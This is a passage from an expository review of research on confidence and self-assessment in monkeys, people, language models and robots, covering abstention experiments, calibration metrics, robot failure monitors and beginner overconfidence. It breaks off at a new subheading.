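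Ackerman checked whether the models were picking at random, picking implausible options or becoming more erratic. Three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1) passed all his checks on both multiple-choice sets. When they changed an answer, they tended to switch to the option they had ranked second.

His checks don't rule out another explanation. A student who hears that a classmate got the capital of Australia wrong can guess that the classmate said Sydney, without knowing anything about herself. A model could avoid the tempting option in the same way. An experimenter could test this by telling the model that somebody else answered wrongly and checking whether it switches answers as often.

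The models were also more likely to change the answers they had been unsure of. A person who could predict her own answers would presumably find it easiest to avoid the ones she was surest of, so if the models predict their own answers at all, they seem to do it differently from us.

### Does confidence cause a model to abstain?

The Delegate Game shows that doubt and passing are correlated, but not that one causes the other. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and Princeton University tried to change a model's confidence directly. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model on 1,000 factual questions with four options each.

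GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. The researchers then added a fifth option, to abstain, and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right, a chosen-forced advantage of about five points. If it had chosen perfectly which questions to answer, it would have scored 100%, since it answered only 43% of them and had got 64% right when it had to answer.

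The researchers calculated GPT-4o's confidence on the first round from its output probabilities, and this was the best predictor of when it would abstain. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as the question's difficulty, the question's wording or how easy the answer was to look up. GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 77%. But confidence accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in its choices.

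The associative model of the monkey with three habits would predict a similar pattern. GPT-4o chose among five numbers in a single step, so it could have chosen the number for abstaining whenever no other number had a high probability. This account less easily explains the finding that a model's stated confidence helps predict abstention even after accounting for its output probabilities.

To test whether internal states affect the decision to abstain, the researchers altered those of Gemma 3 27B. They chose 50 questions the model had answered correctly, 25 on which it had strongly favoured its answer over abstaining and 25 on which it had favoured it only weakly. They averaged the internal states for each group and calculated the difference between the averages. They then added this difference to the model's internal states, or subtracted it, while the model was given 500 other questions.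 The model abstained on 28% of these questions without any change, 66.5% with the strongest shift towards low confidence, and 7% with the strongest shift towards high confidence.

This shows that researchers can find and change something inside the model that controls whether it abstains. It is weaker evidence that what they changed is the model's confidence in being right. The researchers had sorted the questions by how much the model preferred answering to abstaining, so the difference they extracted may partly be a general readiness to answer, and adding that would also produce more answers. A stricter test would sort the questions by the model's confidence when it could not abstain, then check whether the difference extracted that way still changes how often it abstains.

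The researchers also left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions. The other four abstained on 27% to 82%, so abstention rates vary widely between models.

### Following a stated reward

If a correct answer earns 1, an error earns 0 and abstaining earns a stated amount *t*, the best policy is to answer when the probability of being correct is above *t*. Kalai and colleagues proposed putting this rule in the question itself, so that models could use it to decide whether to guess. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested whether small open models follow the rule. It used four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each saved at three stages of training, for a total of 12 versions.

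With *t* at 0.75, the 12 versions abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the average rose to 91%. With that line, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher reward for abstaining made the models abstain slightly less. Some also declined a question at a low *t* but answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent if their belief about the answer stayed the same. One version did this on 40% of questions.

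The 91% abstention rate was a response to the wording, not to the penalty for errors. Under this wording, the models answered only 7% to 9% of the questions, but they got more than 80% of those right, compared with 35% to 61% when they had to answer everything. They seem to have had some information about which answers were reliable, but they did not use the stated reward to decide how reliable an answer had to be before they gave it.

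Moon checked this by showing each model a candidate answer, the probability that it was correct and the rule, then asking whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring *t*, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better on this test, but raising *t* still barely changed how often they abstained on their own answers.

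An ordinary program can apply the rule instead of the model. Moon had the models judge whether each of their answers was true, converted the judgments into probabilities using questions with known answers, and had a program compare the probabilities with *t*. With *t* at 0.5, a model that always abstained would earn 0.5 per question. The models earned 0.525 when they chose whether to answer under the "I abstain" wording, and 0.592 when the program chose for them. Perfect selection would have earned 0.737. The program did better mainly because it answered more questions, not because it chose them better. At higher values of *t*, its advantage was small or uncertain.

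Larger models respond more to a stated reward. Moon reports that the four leading models in Kalai and colleagues' study abstained more as *t* rose, but all four would have earned more by always abstaining when *t* was 0.75 or 0.9. The DeepMind researchers found that GPT-4o abstained more when told to require more confidence, but it was far too cautious. When the instructions required only 46% confidence, it still abstained half the time when its confidence was 80%.

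### Training a model to hesitate

Monkeys learn the value of the opt-out from its payoffs, and developers can train a model in a similar way. If a wrong answer and an abstention both score 0, as in ordinary marking, guessing is never worse than abstaining. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and an error loses λ points, answering is better on average only when the model's chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 90% when an error loses 9 points.

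In November 2025, Mohamadi and colleagues trained models with penalties of this kind, using a method they called Reinforced Hesitation. Moon reports that models trained for a single penalty did better at high penalties than an outside program that applied a threshold to the model's confidence. A single model trained to adjust to the penalty stated in each question responded only weakly. Apparently, it is easier to train a model to have one level of caution than to adjust its caution to the stakes.

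Moon found a similar limit when he trained OLMo 3, a model with 7 billion adjustable numbers, to answer or abstain at two values of *t*, 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.3, a value it had not seen in training, it should have answered more often than at 0.5, but it answered 17% of questions instead of 31%. A version trained at four values correctly answered less often as *t* rose. Yet both versions were fragile. At a *t* of 0.75, the first answered about 1% of questions, but it answered more than 90% when Moon added a request to keep replies to a few words. It had learned to abstain after certain wording, as an animal might learn to skip in response to a certain stimulus.

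### How efficient is the models' confidence?

Skipping depends on both self-judgment and a threshold, so researchers can study self-judgment more directly through ratings of individual answers. Servajean and Servajean gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three tasks with two possible answers, a format that suits meta-d' well. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether the word "the" had been removed from it. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 on at least 10,000 sentences per task. The table shows their M-ratios.

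| Task | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Mistral-Medium-2508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Speech or writing | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Missing "the" | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

All nine M-ratios are reliably below 1, so the models' ratings used only part of the information behind their answers. GPT-5 was the most consistent across tasks. On the missing-word task, its AUROC2 was 0.77, compared with 0.57 and 0.55 for the other two models, but its d' was also more than twice theirs. Its M-ratio, which corrects for skill, was only modestly higher, so most of its AUROC2 advantage came from being better at the task. The M-ratios may be too high, however, because some sentences are plainly harder than others. Models, like people, could raise their M-ratios by giving low ratings to whatever looks hard.

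The same researchers also told the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk if wrong. In most cases the models then gave that answer less readily, and GPT-5 shifted the most. Swapping risky answers for safe ones at random would have lowered d', which measures how well a model tells the two kinds of sentence apart. But d' did not reliably change in 19 of 27 comparisons, which suggests that the models mostly gave up the risky answers for which they had the weakest evidence. These models adjusted to a risk described in words, whereas Moon's smaller models hardly responded to one given as a number.

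#### Why the rating scale matters

Confidence ratings also depend on the scale a model is given. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. On a scale from 0 to 100, each model gave one of its three most common ratings at least 78% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at 100 on 68% of questions, but got only 79% of those right. Like the monkeys that could bet at two levels of risk but not three, the models seem to have a coarser sense of confidence than the scale allows, or at least to report it more coarsely.

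The ratings separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better on a scale from 0 to 20. Dai and Wang's M-ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A scale from 0 to 5 gave the lowest meta-d' for every model. These M-ratios are not comparable with those in the table above, because Dai and Wang calculated both d' and meta-d' from the models' confidence. Their ratio compares two ways of dividing up the same ratings, so it does not show how much of the information behind an answer reaches the rating.

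Earlier versions of Cacioli's *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) gave M-ratios for models that answered open-ended questions, such as trivia. These questions have no pair of possible answers from which to calculate d', so he had to calculate both d' and meta-d' from the same table of confidence and correctness, which forces the ratio towards 1 whatever the model does. He replaced the M-ratio with the proportion of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right that the model's confidence removes. This measure is 0 if confidence is useless and 1 if it reveals every error.

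For four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, this proportion ranged from 0.15 to 0.30 on trivia questions. Clara, the invented participant in the dots task, would score about 0.05. All four models were worst at judging their answers on science and technology. Models with higher scores gained more accuracy by answering only the half of the questions on which they were most confident. Llama-3-8B-Base, which had the highest score, went from 48% right to 74%, while Gemma-2, which had the lowest, went from 63% to 80%.

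Cacioli also withdrew his claim that less accurate models judge themselves better. His automatic marker had marked 53% of one model's correct answers wrong, largely because the model put them inside long sentences. After he corrected the marking, the pattern weakened on one set of questions and disappeared on the other. Marking errors can look like differences in self-knowledge, because a model that is confident in a right answer seems overconfident if the answer is marked wrong.

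### Scoring models against people

None of these experiments tested people on the same questions, so we don't know whether a partial correlation of 0.3 in the Delegate Game is low by human standards. Ackerman suggests running comparable studies with people. In March 2026, Google DeepMind proposed scoring the metacognition of AI systems against that of a representative sample of people.

Comparing people and models fairly would be hard because they differ in skill. Most people could only guess at graduate-level science questions, so a model might seem better at judging itself just because it knows more science. Experimenters could choose questions that people and models answer correctly about equally often, though they would probably need different questions for each.

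They could also avoid rating scales, which models use in unusual ways, by having people play the Delegate Game. People and models would then both choose whether to answer a question or pass it to a teammate. Each player's teammate would have to be about as accurate as the player. Otherwise the player could do well by always answering or always passing, without judging any of the questions.

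## Which of these abilities do robots reproduce?

A player in the Delegate Game gives one answer to one question, but a robot that puts a wine glass on a shelf makes hundreds of small movements, and nobody can be sure that it has succeeded until the end. Its confidence can change along the way, and a warning is more useful if it comes before the glass falls. Most engineers who study this ask whether a number computed inside the robot predicts how the attempt will end. Fewer let the robot use that number to decide what to do, the way a monkey can decide to skip a trial.

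### Confidence in the next movement

The simplest source of confidence is the probability that a robot's controller assigns to its own next movement. OpenVLA, a freely available vision-language-action (VLA) model, divides each movement into seven parts, six for the arm and one for the gripper. For each part, it computes a probability for every possible setting, much as a language model does for the next fragment of text, and the robot uses the most probable one. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) averaged the probabilities of the seven chosen settings to measure the robot's confidence. For example, probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.80, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.99 give a confidence of 0.83.

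This number measures how strongly the controller prefers one movement, not the chance that the glass will reach the shelf. The two should often be high together, because a controller tends to prefer one movement strongly in situations that resemble its training. But *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception. While an empty gripper travels towards an object, it makes no difference whether it is open or closed. If the people who steered the robot in the training recordings opened and closed the gripper at random, the controller will split its probability between the two, and its confidence will drop during a run that is going well.

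Zollo and Zemel tested four VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm, such as "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket". The tasks are grouped into suites, and each suite in their study had 500 runs, with ten tasks and 50 starting arrangements per task. Including compressed versions of OpenVLA, they tested 22 combinations of model and suite. They compared the robot's confidence before its first movement with whether the run succeeded. The calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.046, for a model that succeeded on 94% of its runs, to 0.381, for one that succeeded on 53%.

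A low ECE can come from matching the average success rate, as when Ada said 75% every time in the dots task. OpenVLA succeeded on 82.8% of runs in one suite, so guessing 82.8% every time would give a Brier score of 0.142. OpenVLA's own confidence scored worse, at 0.150, and the constant guess beats the robot's confidence in all 22 combinations. The robot's confidence could still be informative but biased, like Boris's ratings. But when Zollo and Zemel replaced each run's confidence with the average confidence for its suite, which kept the bias, the Brier score usually changed little. The differences in confidence between runs therefore seem to carry little information before the first movement.

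Some of those differences come from the wording of the instruction. Zollo and Zemel had a language model write 20 rephrasings of each instruction and averaged the robot's confidence over them. This lowered OpenVLA's ECE in one suite from 0.088 to 0.053, but its Brier score fell only from 0.150 to 0.145. Rephrasing also changed the controller's proposed actions. In that suite, the first arm movement stayed exactly the same for only 13% of rephrasings, although most changes were small.

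### Halfway is the best time to ask

People judged a visual task more accurately once they had seen it, and a robot's confidence also becomes more accurate once a run is under way. Zollo and Zemel tested two versions of OpenVLA on three suites and measured confidence at 100 points in each run. In all six cases, calibration improved sharply until about the middle of the run, then levelled off or got worse. The gap in confidence between successful and failed runs also tended to be widest around the middle.

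Confidence becomes misleading near the end of a run because the next movement can remain obvious after the task has failed beyond repair. If a bottle has rolled off the table, the run cannot succeed, but the controller may still assign a high probability to moving the arm towards the rack. This resembles anosognosia, but patients with that condition may have lost the ability to compare predicted with actual movement, whereas the controller's probability was never based on such a comparison.

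Zollo and Zemel used the task of putting a wine bottle on a rack to illustrate how a robot might use its confidence. They proposed stopping the robot if its confidence fell into the lowest tenth for that stage of the task while the gripper was close to an object. In one run, confidence dropped sharply before the gripper reached the bottle, which the robot then knocked over. In another, confidence started below the threshold but recovered while the arm was still clear of everything, and the run succeeded. The rule would also have stopped a good run in which confidence dipped during a successful grasp. They did not measure how often the rule would help. A working robot could not apply it in this form, because they defined each stage by how much of the whole run had passed, which is unknown until the run ends.

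### Turning a score into a chance of success

Engineers can correct a biased score with Platt scaling, which needs a modest number of runs that someone has labelled as successes or failures. If *c* is the raw score, the corrected confidence is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(α*c* + β))

A computer picks the values of α and β that best fit the labelled runs. With α = 10 and β = −7, for example, a raw score of 0.70 becomes 50%, 0.83 becomes 79% and 0.95 becomes 92%. This correction serves roughly the same purpose for a robot as a calibration graph did for Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants. Zollo and Zemel found that the seven parts of a movement have different biases, and that correcting each part separately lowered ECE by almost 20% in the best case, compared with a single correction.

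Platt scaling with a positive α keeps the scores in the same order, so it cannot help a robot whose failures get the same scores as its successes. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) found that OpenVLA had this problem on LIBERO's longer tasks. The score was the lowest confidence among the seven parts. Its AUROC, which works like AUROC2 but compares successful and failed runs instead of right and wrong answers, was 0.45, no better than chance.

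Godwin then retrained the controller so that its probabilities would reflect outcomes. He paired moments from successful and failed runs of the same task, each about equally far into its run. Training penalised the controller unless its confidence at the successful moment was at least 0.2 higher than at the failed one. The penalty was the square of the shortfall, so scores of 0.80 and 0.75 gave (0.20 − 0.05)², or 0.0225. On 100 test arrangements, the AUROC of the same score rose to 0.73.

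The retrained robots also did slightly worse at the tasks on average. The original controller succeeded on 58 of the 100 test arrangements, and three retrained versions succeeded on 58, 54 and 53. The drop could be chance, but retraining does change the robot's movements, and it may have made good movements less likely if they happened to come before a failure. A simple classifier trained to predict failure from the unchanged controller's internal states had an AUROC of 0.64. Godwin could not establish that his method was better than this classifier, because the margin of error on the difference included zero.

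### Confidence from familiarity

Many newer VLAs produce a smooth path for the arm without choosing from a list, so they have no probabilities to average. For these models, *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates confidence from how familiar the robot's internal state is, compared with states from successful demonstrations. People also use familiarity to judge whether they know an answer.

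Counting how often a state has occurred is hard because no two states are exactly alike. Huang and colleagues estimated the count by giving each moment in the demonstrations a random list of 64 coin flips, each recorded as +1 or −1, and training a small network to produce the list from the robot's internal state. If a state occurs only once, the network can learn its list exactly, and the squares of its outputs average 1. If similar states occur four times with four different lists, the network's best output is the average of the lists. The numbers then partly cancel out, and their squares average about 1/4. For a state that occurs *n* times, the squares average about 1/*n*, so a large output indicates an unfamiliar state. The method also relies on the network giving a large output for states that never occur in the demonstrations, which this calculation does not guarantee.

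What counts as familiar depends on the stage of the task. An open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign once the robot should have lifted the object. Huang and colleagues therefore also gave the network the current step number. They took either the average or the maximum of the scores so far and used Platt scaling to convert it into a probability of success. They trained the network only on successful runs and used failed runs only to fit the two Platt scaling parameters.

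They tested the method on π0.5, a newer type of VLA that succeeded on about 91% of runs. The table shows averages over three LIBERO suites, with confidence measured halfway through each run.

| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every run | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| Classifier trained on outcomes | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.731 |
| Another measure of familiarity (DeepSVDD) | 0.057 | 0.096 | 0.571 |
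| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.876 |

The constant guess has the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) but ranks failures no better than chance. VLAConf has the highest ECE of the four methods but is by far the best at separating failures from successes. ECE alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing among them.

The AUROC of 0.876 may be inflated. Huang and colleagues measured the progress of a successful run relative to the moment it succeeded. A failed run presumably continued until the time limit, so its halfway point would usually come at a later step. The network received the step number, and the scores in the table use the highest value so far, which cannot fall as a run goes on. Some failed runs may therefore have looked unfamiliar only because they had lasted longer. Hampton had a similar problem, because his monkeys could have declined memory tests by judging how long they had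 waited. Removing the step number from VLAConf raised its Brier score from 0.067 to 0.088, close to that of the constant guess. Huang and colleagues take this to mean that familiarity only makes sense relative to the stage of a task, but the result also fits the explanation based on run length. They acknowledge that the halfway scores are retrospective.

Huang and colleagues also ran 151 trials on a real robot arm. It put a cup on a table in 48 of 50 attempts, put a toy duck in a cooker in 43 of 53, and folded a towel in 24 of 48. The Brier scores for its confidence, where lower is better, were 0.053, 0.155 and 0.271. Predicting each task's actual success rate on every attempt would have scored better, at 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250. The researchers conclude that the confidence signal remains informative on real robots, but these figures do not show that it predicted which attempts would fail.

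### Help on one run in ten

A familiarity score could also decide when a robot hands over a task. Huang and colleagues tested this on 300 simulated runs, in which π0.5 could briefly hand control to a better controller once per run. Its success rate was 88.7% without help and 94.7% with help on the 10% of runs that VLAConf rated riskiest. Help on a random 9% of runs gave 89.7%. Help on every run gave only 92.3%, perhaps because the switch disturbed runs that were already going well. The better controller succeeded on 97.7% of runs when it worked alone.

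Successes rose from 266 to 284 out of 300 when the robot had help on 30 runs. If the other 270 runs were unaffected, at least 18 of the 30 would have failed without help. Thirty runs chosen at random would typically have included only three or four failures. These figures also imply a chosen-forced advantage, which the researchers did not calculate. Even if all 30 runs with help succeeded, the robot succeeded on 254 of the 270 it did alone, or 94%, compared with 88.7% when it had to do all 300 alone.

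However, this analysis was retrospective. Huang and colleagues recorded every run without help, ranked the complete recordings by their highest risk scores, and picked the top tenth. A working robot would have to decide during the run, before knowing whether a later moment would be riskier. The advantage also shrank with more help. Success was 94.3% with help on 20% of runs and 92.0% with help on 30%. A rule that used only elapsed time reached 94.0% with help on 27% of runs, so it is a fairly good monitor in these tasks.

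### Asking a person

A robot may also need help because it cannot tell what a person wants. KnowNo, a method that Ren and colleagues published in 2023, lets a robot ask. A language model proposes several candidates for the robot's next action and scores each one. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), the robot keeps the candidates that score above a threshold, acts if only one remains, and asks the person to choose if there are several.

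The threshold comes from a method called conformal prediction. Suppose an engineer collects 99 instructions for which she knows the right action, and records the language model's score for each right action. She sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest of these scores, so that 90 of the 99 right actions reach it. For a new instruction of the same kind, the right action will be among the candidates that reach the threshold at least 90% of the time. If the threshold is 0.20 and someone asks for "the cup" when there are two on the table, the red cup might score 0.46 and the blue one 0.44. Both reach the threshold, so the robot asks which one the person wants. If the person says "the red cup" and only that cup reaches the threshold, with a score of 0.90, the robot fetches it.

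According to *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026), this limits the risk of failure without checking any individual action, which would be impossible when only the person giving the instruction knows what it means. The engineer can also adjust the robot's caution to the stakes. For a 99% guarantee, she would set the threshold at the lowest of the 99 scores, and the robot would keep more candidates and ask more questions. The guarantee holds only for instructions like those she collected.

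Later methods try to reduce the number of questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) retrains the language model so that it leaves a single candidate more often, while the user still sets the target success rate. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), which translates instructions into a formal language for robots, consults a second language model when the first leaves several candidates. It asks a person only if more than one candidate is on both lists. Two lists that each contain the right answer 90% of the time may both contain it only 80% of the time, so each model needs a stricter target to meet the overall one.

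Kornell's monkeys also asked for hints, mostly on problems they had not yet learned. But KnowNo measures uncertainty about what the person wants, not about whether the robot can carry out the task, so the robot may identify the right cup with certainty and still drop it. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, an earlier planner, SayCan, preferred an action only if it was both relevant to the instruction and likely to succeed in the robot's current physical situation.

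### Choosing a tool before using it

People who choose the easier of two targets have to predict their own accuracy, and many of Zhang and colleagues' participants misjudged the shape of their scatter. A robot can do better if its designers give it an accurate description of its own body. In *Confidence-Aware Decision-Making and Control for Tool Selection*, Anil Meera and Lanillos (2024) simulated robots that chose between two-jointed arms whose parts differed in length and mass. The robot's confidence in an arm was the curvature of a cost function, or how steeply the cost rises as the motor command moves away from the best one. If the cost rises slowly, many commands are about equally good and confidence is low.

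The robot can calculate its confidence in an arm from the arm's dimensions and the precision the task requires, without trying the arm or learning from failures. In tests of 300 random arms, when the task was to reach a position or hold a speed, arms with higher confidence made smaller errors on average, and an unexpected force on the joints disturbed them less. When the task was to hold an acceleration, confidence was the same for every arm, and the errors were also similar.

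These forecasts depend on the description being right, and the experiments were all simulations. The confidence also stays constant while the robot works and would not fall if a joint jammed, so the robot can use it to choose an arm but not to detect that an attempt is going wrong.

Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, propose a broader version for machines that plan with an explicit model of their task. A delivery robot, for example, could simulate many journeys and compare the results with a standard set by its user. If the user needs the parcel within an hour and the robot arrives in time in only 600 of 1,000 simulated journeys, it should report low confidence. If the user can wait two hours, its confidence in the same journey could be high. Because the simulation may be wrong, they would also have the robot check the quality of its planning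 method, the accuracy of its model, how well its goals match the user's, and its past experience. So far they have worked out calculations only for the simulated outcomes and the planning method.

### Monkeys, people, language models and robots compared

In the table, "untested" means only that none of the experiments described so far tested the ability.

| Ability | Monkeys | People | Language models | Robots |
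|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines hard trials | Rhesus monkeys do, capuchins rarely | Yes | Partly, and often in response to visible cues or wording | Hands over risky runs, in a retrospective analysis |
| Chosen-forced advantage | Yes, on memory tests | Yes, when free to withhold answers | About 5 points for GPT-4o | At least 5 points, in the same analysis |
| Forecasts before acting | Yes, before seeing the test | Yes, but poorly for an unseen visual task | Weakly | Hardly at all from action probabilities; yes for simulated tools |
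| Judges afterwards | Yes, by betting | Yes, and better than beforehand | Yes, but loses some of the information | Untested after a run; can stay confident after failing during one |
| Seeks information | Yes, by looking or taking hints | Yes | Untested | Asks a person when several actions seem possible |
| Adjusts to stakes | Partly | Yes | Larger models do, but inaccurately | Only through a target that a person sets |
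| Transfers to new tasks | Yes, from perception to memory | Partly | Unevenly | To some tasks left out of training |

The entries for robots are not equivalent to those for monkeys. Hampton's monkeys chose whether to take a test, and the payoffs gave them a reason to choose well. In the handover analysis, the researchers chose how many runs would get help. None of the robot studies both offered a small, certain reward for skipping a trial and included trials that the robot had to attempt. The abilities in the last column also belong to different systems. For example, one robot can ask which cup to fetch and another has a familiarity score, but neither has both abilities.

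Adjusting to stakes would be the easiest gap to close. An engineer can program the robot to skip a run when its estimated chance of success is below *r*/*R*, the threshold from the raisin example, which monkeys have to learn from experience. It is harder for a robot to estimate that chance accurately for individual runs.

### Is a trained monitor the associative account in hardware?

Many robot monitors learn from past outcomes, as animals do according to the associative account. An engineer labels runs as successes or failures, and a network learns which internal states tend to come before each outcome.

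Francis-Meretzki and colleagues extended the Brier score to cover a whole run and showed that the predictor with the best possible score is the *value function* from reinforcement learning, which gives the reward the robot can expect from each point on. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, this expected reward is the probability of success. They then trained a predictor with a standard method for learning value functions, which moves each estimate towards the next one. If the robot's estimate is 0.6 just before a grasp and 0.9 just after it, training moves the earlier estimate a little towards 0.9, say to 0.63. The robot's monitor is the same kind of learner as the models that Jozefowiez and colleagues and Le Pelley applied to rats and monkeys, but with much richer inputs.

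This does not show whether the monitor assesses the robot itself. By Hampton's criterion, a learned response can still be metacognitive if it relies on a private cue, so what the signal is matters more than how the robot learned to link it with failure.

A robot's action probabilities are private, since someone watching the arm cannot see how close the choice between movements was. They are also useful to a monitor that has learned from outcomes. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues found that a predictor using only these probabilities over time matched or outperformed an earlier failure detector that used the model's internal states. But a close choice between movements is competition between responses, which Basile, Hampton and others tested as an alternative explanation to memory monitoring in monkeys.

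VLAConf's familiarity score comes from internal states, but these mostly encode the camera images, the instruction and the position of the arm, which an onlooker could also see. The score does depend on the robot's own training, though, because a kitchen is familiar only to a robot that has trained in one like it. Two robots with different training should therefore give the same scene different scores. The associative account also fits VLAConf less well than it fits the other monitors, because the familiarity network never learned from a failure.

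A system can't reasonably be denied self-monitoring just because its monitor is a separate part. Huang and colleagues' network reads the states of a controller that it does not alter, so one could say that it assesses the robot much as a supervisor would. But brains also seem to have partly separate mechanisms for confidence and performance, and Godwin's version, which has no separate part, learned from labelled outcomes just as a separate detector would.

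A better test would change the robot's skill and keep the scene the same. An engineer could weaken the gripper's motor so that it drops heavy objects, then check whether the robot's confidence falls before it next tries to lift one. If the monitor has only learned which scenes lead to failure, its confidence should stay the same until an object slips. Washburn and others did something similar when they disrupted a monkey's memory. None of these robot studies included such a test. Until someone runs one, the simplest explanation of the results is that the robots' monitors have learned which situations tend to go badly, which may be enough to prevent failures in familiar settings.

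## Why does self-assessment fail on unfamiliar tasks?

A monitor that has learned to predict a machine's failures in one kitchen may mislead its users in another. Engineers use the term distribution shift for a difference between a machine's training conditions and its current ones. People face a similar shift when they take up a new skill, as do monkeys when shown pictures they did not train on. Confidence can go wrong in two ways after such a shift, and they cannot be distinguished by comparing only average confidence with average success.

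### A wrong scale and a lost ranking

Suppose a robot's monitor estimates each run's chance of success as either 95% or 70%. In the robot's usual kitchen, the monitor gives 95% to 800 of 1,000 runs, and 760 of those succeed. It gives 70% to the other 200, and 140 of those succeed. The robot therefore succeeds on 90% of its runs, and the monitor is perfectly calibrated.

The robot then moves to a kitchen with different cupboards and worse light, where it succeeds on only half its runs. The monitor gives each of its two readings on half of the runs. The table shows two possible outcomes for the monitor. ECE measures calibration and AUROC measures ranking.

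| | Success when the reading is 95% | Success when the reading is 70% | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old kitchen | 95% | 70% | 0 | 0.72 |
| New kitchen, ranking intact | 80% | 20% | 0.325 | 0.80 |
| New kitchen, ranking lost | 50% | 50% | 0.325 | 0.50 |

The monitor has the same calibration error in both versions of the new kitchen, and its average reading in both is 82.5%, which is 32.5 points too high. Suppose the owner wants the robot to attempt a run only if its chance of success is above 60%. The robot will attempt every run in both versions, because both readings are above 60%.

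An engineer could watch 20 runs, ten with a reading of 95% and ten with a reading of 70%, and label each a success or failure. If the ranking is intact, about eight of the first ten and two of the second ten will succeed. She can then replace 95% with 80% and 70% with 20%, and the robot will skip the half of its runs that mostly fail. If the ranking is lost, about five in each ten will succeed, and she can only replace both readings with 50%. The monitor will be calibrated again, but the robot will skip every run.

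So a few labelled trials can roughly correct a wrong scale, although with ten runs at each reading, her new figures could easily be off by 13 points. The trials can't restore a lost ranking, but they will usually reveal the loss, since luck alone would produce a gap of six successes between the two groups only about once in 170 tries. To restore the ranking, she would have to find a signal that separates successes from failures in the new kitchen, which takes many more labelled runs or a different sensor. Similarly, Stone and Opel's art students needed the lecture, not their own record, to get better at telling which answers to trust.

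Confidence can also be higher for wrong answers than for correct ones, as it was when students in Koriat's study matched foreign words that sounded like the wrong translation. This reversed ranking is still informative, because enough labelled trials would show that high confidence signals a likely error.

### A beginner's first few cases

Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning studied how confidence changes as people learn something entirely new. In four of the six studies in *Overconfidence among beginners* (2018), participants learned to make judgments from several unreliable clues, for example by diagnosing "zombie diseases" from physical symptoms. The diseases were invented, so nobody had any experience with them. An account that Dunning co-wrote, reprinted in Hot Air's *Skeptics say "do your own research." It's not that simple* (2022), adds that participants found out after every case whether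 they had been right.

Annie Duke, in *Bad News in the Event of a Zombie Apocalypse*, cites figures from the two psychologists' Harvard Business Review article. At the start, participants were right 55% of the time and estimated their accuracy at 50%. After they had got a few more diagnoses right, they were still right less than 60% of the time but estimated their accuracy at 73%. Later cases contradicted some of their ideas, and their confidence levelled off for a while as their accuracy slowly improved. Their confidence then began to rise again.

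Complete beginners may have been cautious because they had nothing to go on. Someone who has never heard of a disease but has to call a patient healthy or sick knows that she is guessing and that a guess is right about half the time. In a review of research on beginners, summarized on the website Information for Practice, Sanchez credits complete beginners with insight into their poor ability. The figures aren't enough to establish this, because a participant who answered "50%" to everything would look as well calibrated as Ada did in the dots task.

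Sanchez and Dunning trace the surge to theories that participants formed too quickly, from just a few cases. Suppose there are six symptoms, each present in half of all patients and none connected with the disease. After four cases, there is a one-in-eight chance that any given symptom has matched the diagnoses perfectly, either by its presence or by its absence. The chance that at least one of the six has done so is about 55%, so more than half of beginners could find a rule that fits every case they have seen. In the real task the symptoms did help a little, so a rule that looked perfect would turn up even more often, and it would still fail on later cases.

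This also explains why immediate feedback did not keep confidence in check. A calibration graph, like the one Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants saw, makes overconfidence obvious. But a beginner who learns the outcome of one case at a time has to notice the pattern in her own errors, and while her theory is new she has made few.

Ordinary learning from success may be enough to make people overconfident. *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians* (Levy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel, 2015) reports an experiment in which people played a double-or-quits game that grew steadily harder. On average, the players became overconfident faster than they learned how good they were. The paper explains this with a simple model that does not assume people want to flatter themselves. People in the model revise their beliefs in light of evidence, but they are unsure of their own ability,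 look only a short way ahead and do not fully register how much harder the task is getting.

#### When a little knowledge makes things worse

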